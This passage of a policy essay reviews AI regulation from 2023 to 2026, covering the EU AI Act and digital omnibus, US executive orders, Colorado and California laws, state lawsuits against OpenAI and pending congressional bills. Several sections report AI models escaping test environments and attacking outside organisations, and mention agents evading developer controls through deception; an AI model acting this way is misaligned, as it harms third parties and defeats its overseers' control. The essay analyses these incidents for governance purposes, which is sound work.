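A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities, but compute is a less reliable guide to those abilities than testing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A law that defined frontier models by a 10^26 threshold alone would have missed those Claude models. They may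 still have been above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but that threshold will also become outdated. If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, it will miss models as capable as those now just under 10^26.

The drafters allowed for this by making the threshold a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds or change the threshold without new legislation. This requires officials who can judge what a model does.

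### Delay, overlap and cost

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. The European Parliament had passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*:

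- **2 December 2026:** two new bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Generators of synthetic content already on sale before August must mark their output from the same date.
- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk uses listed by field, such as the recruitment tool.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk products, such as the diagnostic software.

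In the omnibus, the EU admitted that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". It blamed late technical standards and the member states' slow progress in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess AI. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, so companies were about to face duties that had not been fully explained. These delays are partly a failure of administration, which could also happen under a sector-specific law. But standards that have to suit every high-risk field are presumably harder to write than standards for one, as the panel's argument suggests.

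Overlap with sector law caused further complaints. Makers of medical software already had to satisfy the device rules, and the Act added requirements on some of the same points. The omnibus gives sector law a larger role for products by letting the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a product law protects people equally well. It also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. General-purpose models belong to no sector, and for these the EU centralised supervision. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing this part of the Act, sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

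Figures on cost are scarce. In its 2021 proposal the Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Nobody can compare this forecast with real costs until the duties apply. The EU concluded that a general duty to ensure staff understood AI had particularly burdened smaller firms, and it softened the duty. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who put code or models online with their papers may face obligations they lack the money and expertise to meet. These are reasons for concern about innovation, but they don't measure how much of it the Act has prevented. It is also too early to tell whether the high-risk rules will produce the "compliance mentality" that the panel feared.

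Defenders of the Act can cite its new bans, such as the one on apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. These apps belong to no regulated sector, and the EU could ban them by amending an existing law rather than passing a new one.

### The first investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, inspect the models and fine the developers. Within weeks it sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

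Two incidents from that summer became the main test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

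The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape probably does not count as such a test. In September MLex (2026) reported a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether the Act needed updating to cover models still in testing.

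Bloomberg's sources, however, thought that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. The European Commission has also stated that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market, so some of their duties apply before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act applies once a company puts a system to use internally. That would cover a system that the company's staff already rely on, but less clearly one that is still being tested.

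The difficulty arises because the drafters modelled much of the Act on product law, which mostly applies once someone sells or uses a product, whereas these models broke into other organisations' systems while still being tested. Sector regulators would hardly have done better, since none oversees AI laboratories. The EU at least has an office that can demand answers, although it is small for the job. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect. The Commission does not expect its planned capacity to evaluate models to be running until 2027.

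## American executive orders, state laws and government expertise, 2023 to 2026

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules on AI since 2023 have come from presidents and state legislatures. President Joe Biden's executive order 14110, of October 2023, combined the two approaches that the 2016 panel had treated as alternatives. Much of the order gave agencies tasks in their own fields. For example, the Treasury had to report on AI-related cyber risks to banks, and the health department had to plan for AI in medicine. Another part applied to models regardless of their use. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

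An executive order mostly binds officials. To put a duty on companies, a president needs a power that Congress has already granted. Biden required companies to report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The Act gave him a much weaker basis for setting safety standards or requiring a licence, and he attempted neither.

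President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duties. Three days later he signed order 14179, directing officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI. Agencies with their own statutes were less affected. The FDA's guidance on software that changes after approval, for example, remained in place. This partly supports the panel's approach, but the guidance lasted because Congress had legislated on medical devices, and Congress could have legislated on AI models too.

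### From fighting state laws to reviewing models

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. It singled out Colorado's law for criticism. But a president cannot preempt, or displace, state law without an act of Congress or a regulation based on one, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump could only sue, put conditions on grants where Congress allowed it, and ask for legislation.

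The administration then changed course on safety. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes the disclosure as voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that some people involved had pushed for mandatory testing, but that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured a voluntary scheme with a 30-day window.

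Within weeks the scheme looked less voluntary. In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finished a testing framework in August but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

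On 29 September Trump signed another order, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The panel had warned that the meaning of AI drifts. The order does not change the term in statutes, because a president cannot amend them. The White House announced an accord with the industry the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

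A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vance and the treasury secretary. By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

The Trump administration started out against AI regulation but now oversees the most capable models centrally, whatever their use. This is quite different from what the panel advised, and it also lacks features a statute would provide, such as published criteria and a clear right of appeal. The next president could end this oversight as quickly as Trump ended Biden's.

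### Colorado: decisions about people

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a law on AI that helps to make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or insurance. It would have required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then repealed it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). They replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the replacement as narrower but still significant for the systems it covers.

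Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, explains that a bank that uses software to turn down a loan will have to disclose its use of AI, show the customer all the data behind the refusal and offer a way to correct mistakes. A customer whose file contains someone else's missed payments, for example, can discover the error and have it corrected. Federal credit law already entitles rejected borrowers to reasons, so the change for banks may be modest. It is probably bigger for employers and landlords, who face less developed rules. Britain's sector-by-sector approach left a similar gap in recruitment.

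Colorado's new law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, only partly counts as regulation of "AI in general". It crosses sectors, which the panel advised against, but it doesn't apply to the great majority of AI systems, which don't make the kind of decisions it covers. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That partly addresses the panel's objection about definition, but someone now has to define how much a program must influence a decision before the duties apply.

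The US Chamber of Commerce is already disputing that borderline. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it argues that the attorney general's draft rules presume a material influence more readily than the statute does. It also complains that nobody has published a cost estimate and that the final rules will arrive shortly before companies must obey them, and it asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that statement does not bind him.

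xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the original law in court in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. The draft rules keep the January date. Colorado has spent two and a half years on a law that nobody has yet had to follow, much like the EU with its high-risk rules. The delays suggest that writing one set of duties for employers, banks and insurers is as hard as the panel expected, though ordinary lobbying could also have caused them.

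### California: the developers of frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

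SB 53 followed a stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design to SB 53. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on rules of this kind, which are based on safety frameworks that companies write and publish themselves.

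SB 53 is closer in scope than Colorado's law to what the panel opposed, because it regulates a technology regardless of how it is used. But its method is closer to the privacy regimes the panel praised, which set broad goals and backed them with transparency and enforcement. SB 53 lets a company choose its own precautions and then holds it to them. The law also avoids the worry about thermostats and chess programs, since it covers only a handful of companies. Its weak point is the compute threshold, because better algorithms let a developer build a frontier model with less computation than the threshold, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported of some Claude models.

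### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance provision. Neither was written for AI, and the nuisance provision dates from 1872.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure conditions under constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. He argues that misleading the public about this would be an unfair business practice, and that exposing everyone's computers to attack would be a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity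 failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

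Florida had sued OpenAI in June, also under general law. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists counts of deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

These cases support the panel's argument because states did not need a new AI law to take a developer to court, even over a danger that isn't specific to one sector. The Unfair Competition Law also forbids any "unlawful" practice, so prosecutors can sue under it over breaches of other statutes, potentially including SB 53. But courts have yet to decide whether an escaped model is a public nuisance, and such a lawsuit comes after the damage.

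Enforcing general law is also a slow way to learn what happened. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted correspondence. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. SB 53 might not have closed that gap, because an escape that hurts nobody may not count as a reportable incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. General law was therefore inadequate for finding out about near misses, and the AI-specific law may have been too.

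### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law. Each would put a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
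- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them even internally, which would cover some of the ground that product law leaves open. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow.

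None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a big change from the summer. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had started in June with a draft that blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because of the preemption. The milder July version would have displaced only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Obernolte has not formally joined the latest version.

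The case for a regulator begins with the events of 2026, when models got out of test environments and attacked other organisations, and no sector agency was responsible for preventing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no preemption of strong state laws. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. A statute would also replace the White House's unpublished framework with rules that people can read and challenge. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

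Many of the objections are practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, warns that a release requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. An agency that falls behind must either delay useful products or approve them without proper review, the two mistakes the panel feared from officials without expertise. The institute adds that with about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design, provided the government hires the testers it needs.

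Rules can also go out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He was defending the July FRONTIER Act, which leaves more to competing verifiers. The SAFE AI Act is open to this problem because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost at once. Licensing also tends to favour companies that can afford it and gives whoever controls the regulator a say over which companies may sell their models.

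The panel's objections apply only weakly to these bills. It opposed uniform rules because a drone and a trading program pose different risks, but the bills address dangers that a single model poses wherever it is used. The panel's defenders would do better to argue that Congress could impose liability for the damage instead of regulating the technology.

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They are very unlikely to pass this year, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

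### Who in government understands AI

Few people opposed the panel's first formal recommendation, that governments at every level acquire technical expertise. The American government made it law but largely failed to carry it out.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 told the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, to identify within 18 months the skills that AI work requires, and to count and forecast the government's AI staff. The office published its list of skills in July 2023, about a year late. In their 2022 study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho also examined the act and two executive orders, and could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. They blamed a lack of leadership and resources, which is plausible because agencies can put more urgent work ahead of building expertise even when nobody opposes it.

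Biden's 2023 executive order started an AI "talent surge", and by July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 hires. The order also required agencies to name chief AI officers, a requirement the Trump administration kept. These officers mainly supervise their agency's own use of AI rather than judge the products it regulates.

Many technical staff then left or lost their jobs in 2025. In February the Associated Press reported that 21 engineers, data scientists and other specialists had resigned from what had been the US Digital Service, after about 40 of their colleagues were laid off. In March the government closed 18F, a software unit of about 90 people. Not all of them worked on AI, but they were the kind of people an agency would ask about it. The FDA dismissed recently hired reviewers of medical devices in February and asked many of them back within days. The panel's approach depends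 on people like these reviewers, and the government has few of them.

The main federal body for testing models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests major developers' models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, though CAISI cannot block a release.

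*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's head took over temporarily. In the autumn CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which calls the centre "tiny". The same reporting, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), says officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced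 by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. Without such a law, an administration can reorganise the centre as it likes.

Britain has invested more than the United States. The taskforce that became its AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 40 people working on AI safety at the EU AI Office. The staff numbers are not strictly comparable, because the EU's officials also enforce a law, while the British institute only does testing and research and has no legal powers.

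In all three places, the specialists in general-purpose models work mainly in central bodies. Sector agencies have kept expertise in their own products, as the FDA has in medical software, but few could examine a frontier model themselves, and it would make little sense for each to build its own laboratory. Calo made much the same case for pooling expertise in 2014. An agency that finds a general-purpose model inside a medical device or a bank's lending system needs specialists to consult. In the United States, the obvious place to find them is a small centre without a permanent director.
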